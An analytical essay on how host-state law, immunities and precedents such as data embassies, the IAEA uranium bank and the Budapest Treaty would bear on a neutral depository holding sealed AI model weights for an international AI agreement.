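# Host-state jurisdiction and legal immunity for a neutral AI escrow depository

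## What a neutral AI depository would hold and why its location matters

A neutral AI depository is a proposed institution that would keep sealed material from artificial intelligence (AI) systems on behalf of states that had agreed to limit AI development. It would open that material only under conditions the states had set in advance. The idea comes from escrow, the commercial practice in which two parties who do not trust each other leave money, deeds or source code with a third. No known treaty has created such a depository, so working out how the law would treat one means reasoning from precedents: international organizations and their host countries, embassies, and the export rules that already cover software and technical data.

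Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will train a more powerful AI model for ten years. Each already has a strong model, and each suspects that the other will secretly improve its own and pass off the result as the old one. So each copies its model as it stands on the day of signing, encrypts the copy and sends it to a custodian in another country, C. The custodian cannot read either file. If B later accuses A of cheating, the two governments can have A's deposit opened under supervision and compare it with the model A is running. If the ten years pass without a dispute, the custodian returns both deposits unopened. C is the host state. A's model probably belongs to a company, in which case the company is the depositor and A is its home state. Any state outside the arrangement is a third state.

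A loses nothing by making the deposit, because it still has the original. B gains a fixed point of comparison, but only if it could check on the first day that the sealed file held A's best model. A stricter agreement would require A to destroy its own working copies, so that it could run the model again only with the depository's help. B would then have to verify that no copy survived, which is much harder to prove.

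### What could go into the vault

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together with its architecture, the plan for how those numbers combine, they make up the working model. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive. At that price, three drives would hold the whole model with room to spare for $270, and they would fit in a coat pocket. Sending the model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little less than an hour.

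Unencrypted weights are both the most useful deposit and the most dangerous. The depository could test the model whenever the parties asked, but a thief with enough chips could also run it and retrain it to remove its maker's safeguards. A court could order a copy into evidence, or award the drives to a creditor as an asset of the company that made the model. Either way, someone new would have a working copy, and no later ruling could undo that.

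Encrypting the weights would limit what a thief or a court could do without the key. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposed file format for distributing protected models, assumes an adversary who can inspect and copy the entire file, and aims to make it computationally infeasible for that adversary to use the model in any way without the key. If that holds, a thief who copied all 4 terabytes could not use them. A court could not read the drives either, but it could keep them from A and B, and the custodian would then have failed at its job of producing the deposit on demand. The protection also depends on a trustworthy key service, which *CryptoTensors* assumes exists and whose defence it leaves out of scope. A judge who could not read the files would turn next to whoever holds the key.

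One answer is to split the decryption key so that nobody holds all of it. *HE-OFT* (2026) uses such a scheme for joint computation on encrypted data. Each of *N* parties keeps a share of a secret key, and any *t* of them can decrypt together, but fewer than *t* shares reveal nothing about the contents. With five shares and a threshold of three, the parties could still decrypt after two shares were destroyed, and a thief who stole two would learn nothing.

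Choosing how many shares of a key are needed to open a model is as much a political decision as a technical one. If A, B and the depository each hold one share of the key to A's model and two shares suffice, B and the depository can open it without A's knowledge. If all three are needed, each holder has a veto, and so does any government able to pressure a holder. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the same point about keys that license the use of AI chips: if a licence requires all five keys held in five places, destroying one key blocks every future licence. Where the shares are held also matters, because two shares in different buildings are legally close to being one share if they are under the same judge.

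The parties could also deposit only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes, that changes completely if the file changes at all. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. The inspecting side receives hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the readable data and must produce any piece of it on challenge. They calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. Hashes would be almost useless to a thief, and a court that obtained them could only use them to check whether a file had changed. But the operator must keep storing the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires. If the operator loses the data or refuses to hand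 it over, the depository can show that something is missing but cannot supply it.

Training records are the bulkiest and most awkward category. They include code, logs, intermediate versions of the model, and datasets that can run to petabytes. A thief could learn from them how to build the next model. Litigants would also want them, since they may show whose copyrighted work or personal data was used in training. Baker and colleagues note that data kept for verification might include medical records or classified intelligence. Their remedies include deleting it after a few days, encrypting it in a physically secure data centre, and keeping it in the data owner's own jurisdiction. The last of these conflicts with foreign deposit, but may well be the better option for the most sensitive records.

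### The legal ideas involved

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's power to make and enforce rules for the people and things on its territory. If a drive is stored in a vault in the host state, C, then C's police can seize it with a warrant, C's courts can decide who owns it, and C's parliament can change the law on both seizure and ownership. A treaty between A and B does not bind C unless C joins it or signs a separate agreement. The host state usually signs a headquarters agreement, which is a treaty with an international organization that sets the organization's legal status in that state.

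The host can grant the depository two kinds of immunity in such an agreement. Immunity from jurisdiction protects it from being sued or prosecuted in C's courts, and immunity from execution protects its property from being seized to enforce a judgment. The depository needs both because a creditor who has already won a case elsewhere may only want C's courts to hand over the drives.

Inviolability bars the host's authorities from entering, searching, seizing or otherwise interfering. Immunity is a defence for someone already facing a case, whereas inviolability is meant to stop the police from entering in the first place. Neither turns the building into foreign soil. An embassy stands on the host's territory, and so does a data embassy, a data centre abroad whose contents the host agrees to treat much like an embassy's. Harack and colleagues note that, whatever the legal agreements, the host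 can seize the site by force or, short of that, control which people and equipment reach it and monitor the signals that leave it.

Export controls are a home state's rules that certain goods, software or technology may leave only with a licence. They can apply to uploads as well as physical shipments. United States law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. A foreign engineer from the depository could therefore trigger a licence requirement by reviewing controlled source code in California before it is shipped. The US government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

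### How the law could defeat a deposit

In the example of A, B and C, with D as a third state, at least six legal events could cause the arrangement to fail. The first two occur before the material reaches C.

| Event | Who acts | What happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused export licence | A | The sealed model never leaves home | A licence or exemption in A's own law |
| Secrecy prosecution | A | Prosecutors charge the staff who handed over the material with disclosing secrets | Authorization under A's secrecy law |
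| Search warrant | C | Police enter the vault and copy or remove the drives | Inviolability |
| Civil seizure | C's courts, at a private party's request | A creditor or claimant ties up the drives | Immunity from jurisdiction and from execution |
| Sanctions | D | Banks and hardware suppliers stop dealing with the depository | An exemption from D |
| Blocked release | C | A and B agree to open or move a deposit, and C forbids it | A duty on C to allow agreed releases |

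C can rule out only three of these by promise. A still controls the export licence and the secrecy prosecution, however generous the headquarters agreement is, and D has made no commitments. The blocked release is a more serious risk than it may first appear, because a host may only have to withhold a permit to stall a release, whereas a warrant or a lawsuit needs some legal ground. The host can also do this when the deposit matters most.

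### Neutral facilities in published proposals

Researchers on AI verification, which means checking that states keep to an agreement, have come close to this subject but have not quite addressed it. They mostly want a computing facility that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a "mutually trusted data center", secure enough that one state could re-run part of another's declared work there without secrets leaking. They call such infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues likewise list small, jointly secured computing clusters among the things that still need to be built.

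The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues describes the fullest version. The state under inspection would run its AI work in a data centre whose hardware both sides have checked, producing cryptographic commitments (in effect, hashes) during the work. It would later reveal the underlying data inside a second, neutral data centre, where software would confirm that the data match the commitments and run the other side's tests. Both governments would learn the result, and the facility would then delete the data.

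That deletion is the main difference between a neutral data centre, which holds secrets for the length of a test, and a depository, which might hold them for a decade, through changes of government in the host state and any number of lawsuits. Both raise the problem of where to put the building, so the report's proposals for a neutral data centre are useful here. The centre would be under the authority of a third state or an international institution, and nothing would go in or out in normal operation unless both sides agreed. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines on its own. According to the report, the choice of location is likely to be a key part of any negotiation, and a neutral host state may be one of the best options. The report also suggests using several sites in different countries, so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

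They also consider moving large amounts of ordinary AI computing to neutral ground, where a state that quit the agreement would lose it. This works as a bond because chips, unlike weights, exist in one place at a time. It could also make the site a target. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 on the grounds that their computing power supported one belligerent's military operations. The outages, he reports, spread to uninvolved neighbouring states. A vault of sealed drives that does no computing would give an attacker less of a pretext.

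The report contains little about the law. Its discussion of location covers about three of its more than 150 pages. It treats the host's power as a matter of politics and physical control, describes the politics as beyond its scope, and does not discuss legal immunity.

The draft treaties do not fill this gap. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, describes the most detailed institution. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a 15-member executive council and a technical secretariat. On request, states would have to give the agency copies of models from declared training runs, including the final trained version, and the agency could test them at its own facilities. In practice, it would become a depository for much of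 the world's permitted AI. Yet the draft has no article on the agency's seat, host state or immunities, and it mentions Geneva only as the venue for a review conference. It requires "robust security practices" for custody but does not provide for returning models to a state that withdraws. It also lets the director-general release detailed information to the public if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, which many depositors would find alarming. The drafters write that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration, so these are gaps to fill more than errors.

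A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts the United States and China in charge, each with a veto over the technical body. Inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of a training site, but the state must supply copies of the model when the technical body asks. The article that sets up these organs provides for a budget and a director-general but does not specify a seat. The custodian would also be only weakly neutral, because it would answer to its two largest depositors.

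Past practice offers some reason to doubt that two rival states would want a neutral custodian. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, found that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while 47.4% of multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution. But those figures concern inspectors, who leave when their work is done. A deposit has to stay somewhere, and without a third party, one state's model would have to be held in the other.

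The literature is very thin. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to whistleblower protection. Depositing models with a third party is not among them. They assessed only technical feasibility, explicitly excluding legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. They also left out proposals about institutional design, so the absence of custody from their list is weaker evidence of a gap in the literature. Still, nobody in the field seems to have drafted even a sample headquarters agreement for the neutral facility that several of these schemes depend on.

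## Choosing the legal form of the depository

Before A and B can ask C for a headquarters agreement, they have to decide who will sign it. They have five realistic options: a new organization set up by treaty, a unit of an existing organization such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a commercial escrow agent, a data embassy for each depositor state, or a private foundation to which C grants privileges. The choice matters because the holder of an immunity can normally waive it or insist on it.

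| Form | Who holds the immunity | What creates it | Whom it binds | Time to set up | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty organization | The organization | A founding treaty and a headquarters agreement | The members and the host | Probably several years | The members, or the host by ending the headquarters agreement |
| Unit of an existing organization | The parent organization | A decision of its governing bodies, perhaps an amended statute | States that already accept the parent's immunities | A year or two if the parent's mandate stretches that far, much longer if not | The parent's governing bodies |
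| Commercial escrow agent | Nobody | A contract | The people who sign it | Probably weeks | The signatories, a court, or the agent's creditors |
| Data embassy | The depositor state | A treaty between that state and the host | Those two states | At least two years for Estonia | Either state, on 24 months' notice in Estonia's case |
| Private foundation with privileges | The foundation | An agreement with the host | The host | About 19 months for the Red Cross in Luxembourg | Either side, on six months' notice in the same case |

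The times for the data embassy and the foundation come from real cases. The others are estimates.

### International organizations, new and old

A state's immunities abroad rest on the idea that states are equals, but an international organization has a narrower claim. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) explains that states grant an organization immunity so that it can do its job independently, and that it relies on its host because it has no territory of its own. The depository's job would be to keep files away from everyone, including the host, so this reasoning supports very broad protection. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), report that the prevailing view counts documents received from others as part of an organization's archives. On that view, A's sealed file would become inviolable when it arrived,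 even if A still owned it.

A new organization would need two instruments. In the founding treaty, A, B and any other members would create the organization, fix its voting rules and set the conditions for opening a deposit. In the headquarters agreement, C would promise the immunities. This form is attractive because the members can promise immunities too. If D joined the treaty, D's courts would have to respect the depository's immunities, as C's courts would. The United Nations has had a general convention of this kind since 1946, and later agreements have often copied it.

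The drawback is that A and B would have to negotiate all this while they still distrust each other. Both would expect seats on the council, and each might hold a veto there, as the United States and China would in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would also have to settle what happens to A's deposit if A withdraws.

A unit of the IAEA would avoid some of that work. The agency already has legal personality, immunities and a headquarters in Vienna, and states that accept its immunities would owe them to the new unit without signing anything. But those immunities exist to serve the agency's functions, which concern nuclear energy, so a creditor could argue that they don't cover a vault of AI models. To rule out that argument, the member states would probably have to amend the agency's statute, which would give every state that disliked the AI agreement a chance to obstruct it. Even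 if the amendment passed, A and B would not control the unit's budget or its survival. The agency's other disputes would also affect the unit. If A were already fighting the IAEA over nuclear inspections, it might not want to leave its best model in the agency's custody.

### A commercial escrow agent

Companies already sell escrow for AI systems. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?*, a vendor's description of its own service, sets out a three-party contract. The depositor gives model weights, training data, prompts and configuration files to an agent, who holds them. The beneficiary, usually a business that depends on the system, can request the deposit when an event listed in the contract occurs. These events include the depositor's insolvency or a serious breach, and sometimes a steep price rise or the withdrawal of a model version. After a request, the agent notifies the depositor, allows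 time for a dispute, and delivers the material. The beneficiary gets a right to use it for a stated purpose, but not ownership.

A and B could borrow most of this procedure. They would replace insolvency with another trigger, such as a formal accusation of cheating that an agreed panel has found serious enough to investigate. They would also drop Codekeeper's daily updates, because they want a fixed copy from the day of signing. At Codekeeper's highest level of checking, engineers rebuild the system from the deposit and run it. They could not do this with weights that the custodian cannot read, so A and B would have to run that test together before sealing the file.

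Commercial escrow is weak because a contract binds only the people who sign it. C's police and courts could still seize the drives, the escrow agent could go bankrupt, or the agent's home state could forbid it to deal with B. A and B can choose the governing law and the court for disputes between themselves, but no clause in their contract will stop a prosecutor. Commercial escrow might still be good enough for a trial run with an obsolete model, or for storing hashes.

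### The Estonian data embassy

A data embassy has the opposite strengths. It gives a state excellent protection against the host, and it has no release procedure at all.

Estonia devised the model to keep its government running if it lost its own servers. Cyberattacks in 2007 had shown how heavily the country depended on digital services (ComplexDiscovery, *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, 2026). According to e-Estonia (2020), the government's showcase for its digital services, work began in 2015 and Estonia planned to back up ten datasets, including the population register, the land register and the court system's files. Estonia chose a government data centre in Luxembourg, and the two prime ministers signed a treaty on 20 June 2017.

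The treaty's text is in the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg …“* (2017). No Luxembourg official may enter Estonia's rooms without the approval of Estonia's representative, although officials may presume approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg must guard the rooms as well as it guards its own. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and everything stored on it counts as Estonian state archives, which nobody in Luxembourg may search or seize. The treaty gives no immunities to people. If the two states disagree about its meaning, three arbitrators decide.

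Estonia could have tried to rely on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects ordinary embassies and their archives, but it is far from clear that a rack of servers with no diplomats nearby is part of an embassy. In the preamble to their own treaty, Estonia and Luxembourg call the convention "not sufficient" for hosting data. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the convention does not apply to it, although the new immunities largely imitate the convention's. Laura Kask, who gave the Estonian side in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, said Estonia did not want to be the first country to find out in court whether the convention applied. A depository for AI models would resemble an embassy even less, so A and B should not count on the convention either.

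The process was not quick, even between Estonia and Luxembourg, two friendly members of the European Union. The governments signed a memorandum of understanding in November 2016 and the treaty seven months later. Luxembourg's deputies approved the treaty on 14 November 2017 (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi 7185*, 2023). In Estonia, the bill had only just passed its first reading in February 2018 (Eesti.ca, 2018). Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

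### Why a data embassy fails as escrow

Suppose A and B each sign an Estonian-style treaty with C and rent rooms side by side. A puts its encrypted model in its room. Neither C's police nor any creditor can touch it. But A's representative can go in at any time and remove the drives or replace the model with a weaker one.

If B then accuses A of cheating and asks to see the deposit, A can refuse. C cannot help, because its officials would break C's treaty with A by entering the room. B cannot go to arbitration, because the tribunal hears only disputes between A and C. A and C could also amend the treaty without B's consent. Ending the treaty would not help B either, because after the 24 months' notice C may hand the archives only to A.

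The Estonian treaty covers the case in which nobody can identify Estonia's representative, as might happen after an invasion. Luxembourg must then protect the archives as it protects its own and hand them only to a legal representative of Estonia. That rule is sensible for a small state worried about its survival but wrong for B, which needs someone other than A to be able to open or receive the deposit. Because the depositor state controls its own room, the other parties gain no assurance that it will ever release the material, and B is roughly where it would be if A had kept the model at home.

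Some partial fixes are possible, though none of them would give B the model if A had removed it. B could hold a hash of A's file, which would expose a substitution when the file was eventually opened. C could promise to tell B whenever anyone entered A's room, so B would at least learn that something had gone in or out.

A more serious repair would transfer the right of entry from A to a representative whom A and B appoint together. The room would then be a small joint depository rather than A's embassy, and the treaty would have to specify who exercises its immunities when A and B disagree. Pure data embassies may still have a modest use in the scheme for storing material that a state is supposed to control by itself, such as its own share of a decryption key.

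### Data embassies by statute: Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

Bahrain and Saudi Arabia have tried to offer something similar through their own legislation. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, contrasts this approach with Estonia's and judges that a host can put legislation in place faster than a treaty.

Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018 lets foreign law govern data in designated cloud environments on Bahraini soil, subject to case-by-case approvals involving individual providers. In the Forum's example, data hosted in Bahrain's cloud centres can remain under Swiss law. This suits a foreign bank that wants cheap computing without a second set of privacy rules, but it is a poor fit for escrow. If a company from country A stores its weights in Bahrain under A's law, A's courts may be able to order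 the company to delete them or bring them back. Bahrain can also change the protection without asking a treaty partner, because it comes from a Bahraini statute.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law is more ambitious. It would create three types of hub, each of them a data centre or a separate part of one:

- A private hub would hold only a foreign state's data and services, under that state's law. The state would first need a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agreement would set the immunities for its staff, premises, communications, data and technology. This is the closest to Estonia's arrangement, and the mention of staff goes beyond it.
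- An extended hub would let a private operator host its own or its customers' services under the foreign state's law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, another law firm's account, describes it as an extension of the private hub that requires a further arrangement.
- A virtual hub would hold customers' data on shared infrastructure, under the law of the foreign state where the customer is based.

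The virtual hub is the most interesting of these for escrow because, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, courts in the customer's state could issue binding orders to disclose, produce or preserve the data. Saudi authorities would help to enforce final orders, but could intervene if the kingdom's vital interests were at stake. In theory, a depository based in a neutral fourth country could keep its vault in a virtual hub and leave disputes over release to its home courts. But A and B would still be relying on Saudi Arabia never to regard a frontier AI model as a vital interest, which seems unwise.

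The draft would also give the depository little time to leave. Bird & Bird reports that the Saudi Council of Ministers could terminate an arrangement, and Reed Smith reports that privileges would then last for an agreed period or for up to 120 days.

This is hypothetical for now. The Saudi communications regulator, CST (2025), invited public comments on the draft from 14 April to 14 May 2025. CMS's undated guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, lists it as not enacted. The World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026, and there seem to be no later reports of its adoption.

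### The World Economic Forum framework

The same white paper by the Forum and Bain, published on 11 May 2026, contains a general framework for digital embassies, the Forum's term for data embassies that may also run computing work. The framework sorts the questions a host and its guest should settle into five groups: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. It is not binding, and the Forum presents it as a starting point for bilateral agreements rather than a replacement for them.

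Parts of the framework would be useful to a depository. The Forum recommends that the parties log every request for access by the host or an outsider, and that an independent body, perhaps a joint commission, regularly review audit results. A, B and C could sit on such a commission. But the Forum wrote the framework for guests who want to be able to leave, and one of its principles is that a guest must be able to move its data and workloads out without being locked in. Escrow, by design, requires some lock-in. Another principle is that guests may use end-to-end encryption with no keys held by intermediaries. A and B may instead want a neutral body to hold a share of the key, so that neither of them can block an agreed opening alone.

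Switzerland has helped to promote the idea. At the Forum's meeting in Davos on 20 January 2026, Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss State Secretary for Foreign Affairs, compared the planned framework to a Vienna Convention for digital embassies, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). Fasel argued that states should not have to invent new rules for each bilateral deal. He also expected hosts to compete for this business and thought that Swiss neutrality and stability would help. Similarly, the Swiss government's digital strategy for 2026 aims to strengthen the country's role as a trusted "digital host state", according to Digital4Planet's *Federal Council Adopts Digital Switzerland Strategy 2026 with New Focus on Sovereignty*. But Switzerland looks more like a supporter and prospective host than a co-author, since the white paper lists no Swiss official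 among its contributors.

Fasel's comparison also makes the framework look stronger than it is, because the Vienna Convention is a treaty that binds the states that join it. An equivalent treaty for data could bind D as well as C, which would help a depository far more than another set of principles.

### A private foundation with privileges

The ICRC has already adapted Estonia's clauses for a non-state custodian. In 2022 it agreed with Luxembourg to open a "delegation for cyberspace" there, with an office and space in a data centre. Raab-Gray and Marelli say that key definitions in the agreement follow the Estonian treaty. The protected data centre may belong to the government or to a commercial provider.

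The ICRC's legal status is a promising precedent for the depository. The ICRC began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law, and its governing assembly still consists of individual Swiss citizens, with no seats for governments. Switzerland recognized its international legal personality in a headquarters agreement, the *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss Federal Council* (1993). The two sides have since amended the agreement to better protect documents and communications in a digital world, as Swissinfo reports in *Switzerland and ICRC update HQ accord to boost ‘capacity for action’*. Luxembourg promised to treat the ICRC no less favourably than an intergovernmental organization, in an agreement reproduced in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg …* (2022).

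Luxembourg made the ICRC several promises that it had not made to Estonia. It will not interfere with the ICRC's archives by cyber means. The ICRC's staff are immune from legal proceedings over their official acts, so a court cannot force them to testify about what they hold. If Luxembourg negotiates an agreement to share data with another state for criminal investigations, it must make clear that the agreement does not cover the ICRC's data. A depository would need a similar exclusion, or D's prosecutors might ask C's police to obtain data that they could not demand themselves.

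A foundation of this kind would solve the main problem with data embassies, because the custodian, not the depositor, would hold the immunity. A could not order the foundation to return the drives. A and B would not sit on its board, but they would have to agree on its first trustees and on the conditions for release. Raab-Gray and Marelli report that others have seen the ICRC's all-Swiss assembly as a guarantee of its neutrality. They are describing their own employer, but more than 110 states have granted the ICRC privileges and immunities, which suggests that a private body can win this kind of trust.

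A new foundation could not simply ask for the same treatment as the ICRC, which has a mandate from states in the Geneva Conventions and has had more than 160 years to earn its reputation. A and B could supply a mandate by naming the foundation in their own treaty. C would also need the power under its own law to grant privileges to a private body, which the Host State Act governs in Switzerland. The agreement would bind only C. The ICRC has had to build up its protection through separate agreements and national laws, and a foundation with a bank account or a backup vault in D would likewise have to secure protection there. A treaty organization is the better choice if A and B need protection in many countries, but the foundation is probably the best of the five options if they need a working custodian within about two years.

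They would have to bargain hard over the termination terms. Either Luxembourg or the ICRC can terminate their agreement on six months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the archives only to the ICRC, which is the right rule for a custodian. But six months is very little time to find another host. Even though the ICRC and Luxembourg were on excellent terms, it took them just over 19 months to go from a memorandum of understanding in January 2022 to an agreement in force in September 2023. Estonia's 24-month notice period would have covered that. A depository should ask for at least as much, and A and B should agree in advance who will hold the drives if the notice period ends before a new host is ready.

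## What existing international depositories agreed with their hosts

Luxembourg's agreements with Estonia and the ICRC cover data that only its owner is likely to want back. A and B can learn more about escrow from custodians that hold uranium, microbes, seeds and money, because some have dealt with export bans, court seizures and two parties who did not trust each other.

### Uranium in Kazakhstan

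The IAEA's uranium bank is probably the best model for a headquarters agreement. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the material used to make ordinary reactor fuel, in 60 cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the uranium and offers it to member states that cannot get fuel any other way. The agency bought the uranium with donors' money, so no depositor could demand it back.

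The host agreement, signed in August 2015, appears in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). Kazakh law and courts govern the bank by default, but the agency's protections are broad exceptions to that rule. The agency's property is immune from court proceedings, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it, even by passing a new law. If the agency waives its immunity in a lawsuit and loses, the other party still cannot seize its property. The definition of that property also seems to include assets the agency manages but does not own. A depository should copy that definition, because A would probably want to keep ownership of its model.

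Outsiders need the consent of the agency's director general to reach the uranium, with three exceptions. Kazakh regulators may carry out safety and security inspections, the plant's staff may do their contracted work, and officials may enter if there is an emergency or the threat of one. The plant must log each of these visits and report it to the agency. The agency may also fit its own locks and seals.

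Copying the emergency exception unchanged would be risky, because C's government might decide that a powerful AI model is itself a threat to the public and remove it. A and B should limit emergency entry to fires, floods and similar accidents, and require C's officials to leave the drives sealed.

Kazakhstan is responsible for the bank's safety and security. The plant has the main responsibility for both, according to the IAEA (2019), and the agency sends missions to review its work. Kazakhstan must also amend its laws where necessary to apply the agency's standards, and must warn the agency of any legal change that could affect the bank. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that a six-person review team visited in September 2025 and found all the necessary measures in place but recommended improvements. This split would suit an AI depository. C would supply guards,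 power and fire protection, while the depository would control the locks and monitor the guards.

Section 1 of the host's promises should require it to let the material leave, and the Kazakh agreement is unusually good on this point. The agency's property is exempt from import and export bans, and Kazakhstan may not obstruct its movement, subject to safety rules and advance notice. The agency must send a list of what it wants to move at least 90 days ahead, and the route at least 30 days ahead. Ninety days would be far too long if B had just accused A of cheating. The parties could avoid the delay by opening the deposit inside C.

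Kazakhstan could not promise passage through its neighbours' territory, so the IAEA made separate transit agreements with Russia and China. It signed the first on 18 June 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *China may act as transit route for new fuel bank*, and the second on 5 April 2017. Both countries agreed to ensure safe and secure passage to and from the bank. The agency also needed transport contracts with a Russian and a Kazakh company, as EEAS's *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational* notes. The first 32 cylinders travelled from France through Russia by truck, ship and train. Kazakhstan's own uranium company supplied the other 28, but a plant in Russia had enriched the contents. The route through China gives the agency some protection if Russia refuses passage, although it would still have to arrange the journey.

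To buy from the bank, a state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which opens its nuclear activities to inspection, and the agency's board must not be considering any safeguards problem there. *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, in The Astana Times, reports that, according to the plant, no country had asked for the reserve since it opened. The bank is good evidence that a host will sign strong promises, but because the procedure is untested, it only weakly suggests that a host will keep them under pressure.

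In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian of Iran's uranium under a deal between Tehran and Washington. That would be a harder test, and much closer to the problem A and B face, because the material would come from one side of an ongoing dispute.

Setting up the bank took almost nine years. The IAEA's board authorized it in December 2010, Kazakhstan offered to host it the following July, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* mentions reports in 2013 that earthquake risk and local opposition had ruled out the Ulba plant as the site. Some of the time was spent on a warehouse and on buying uranium, and a vault of drives would need far less construction and purchasing. Even so, adding an AI unit to the IAEA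 would probably take more than a year or two.

The agreement runs for ten years from 31 January 2017 and renews for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice. Neither side appears to have given notice by the January 2026 deadline. During a term, Kazakhstan can leave only by mutual consent, or on a year's notice after a serious breach by the agency. The agency can take any dispute about this to three arbitrators. If the bank has to move because Kazakhstan breached the agreement, Kazakhstan pays for the move.

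These terms are much better for a custodian than the ICRC's six months. But the first period began almost three years before any uranium arrived. If A and B want to store their models for ten years, the period should begin on the day of the first deposit.

### Microbes and the patent system

The Budapest Treaty of 1977 comes closer to escrow, because it gives outsiders a right to material that the depositor might prefer to keep. An inventor who wants a patent must explain the invention well enough for others to reproduce it. A written description of a new microbe may not be enough, so the inventor deposits a sample with a recognized laboratory. Under the treaty, every member state that uses such deposits must accept one made at any recognized laboratory. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, administers the system, which is still growing. WIPO's *Budapest System* lists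 Brazil's accession in October 2025 and a new depositary in Indonesia in February 2026.

The host state must assure the treaty's other members that the laboratory will continue to exist, remain impartial, keep deposits secret and serve all depositors on the same conditions. It does not promise the laboratory immunity, so the host's police and courts have their usual powers over the laboratory, which may be a private company. The treaty also does not settle who owns a deposited microbe.

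WIPO's *Regulations Under the Budapest Treaty* (2023) requires depositors to agree not to withdraw a microbe for at least 30 years, or for five years after the latest request for a sample if that is later. The laboratory must not reveal that it holds the deposit, except to someone entitled to a sample. A patent office can obtain a sample by declaring that it needs one for a patent procedure. Other people can usually obtain one with the depositor's permission or with a patent office's certificate that they are legally entitled to it. The laboratory does not have to judge patent disputes, and the depositor cannot veto a valid request.

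A and B could use almost the same procedure, with the panel that screens accusations of cheating in place of the patent office. The depository would check the panel's certificate without deciding who was right. Under the Budapest rules, the laboratory tells the depositor about a release only afterwards. I would change this so that A is told beforehand and sends someone to watch.

In Article 5 of the treaty, the member states also recognize that it is "highly desirable" to restrict the export or import of deposited microbes only where national security, health or the environment makes this necessary. The article covers microbes on their way to a laboratory as well as those already there, and A and B should copy that scope. The rest of the article would give them almost no protection, because it creates no duty and allows restrictions for national security, which is the reason a government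 would give for stopping a frontier AI model at the border. A and B would each have to promise to license the agreed deposits, much as US export rules already make exceptions for some international inspectors.

If a laboratory cannot supply a sample because the microbe has died or an export ban blocks the shipment, the treaty lets the depositor make a new deposit. In the case of an export ban, the new deposit goes to a different laboratory. The depositor keeps the original date if it acts within three months of hearing about the problem, and it must sign a statement that the new microbe is the same as the old one. With an AI model, A and B can compare the new file's hash with the one they recorded on the first day. This is a better check than a signed statement, which would invite A to substitute a weaker version.

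If a laboratory stops doing its job, its host must ensure, as far as possible, that its samples and files go promptly to another recognized laboratory. An AI depository would benefit from a similar rule, with the successor named in advance.

### Seeds in Svalbard

Norway opened the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic in 2008. It holds more than a million seed samples, nearly all duplicates of samples held in other gene banks. Norway owns the vault, but depositors keep ownership of their seeds. The staff do not open the boxes, and only the depositor can withdraw them or authorize someone else to receive them.

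Depositors at the Svalbard Global Seed Vault rely on a standard agreement with Norway and on Norway's reputation, without the immunities that the IAEA has in Kazakhstan. Norwegian law also limits what they can send. The vault does not store genetically modified seeds, for instance, because Norway requires special approval for them. An AI depository could face the same problem if its host state passed a law against possessing certain models, so the host should exempt sealed deposits from such laws at the outset.

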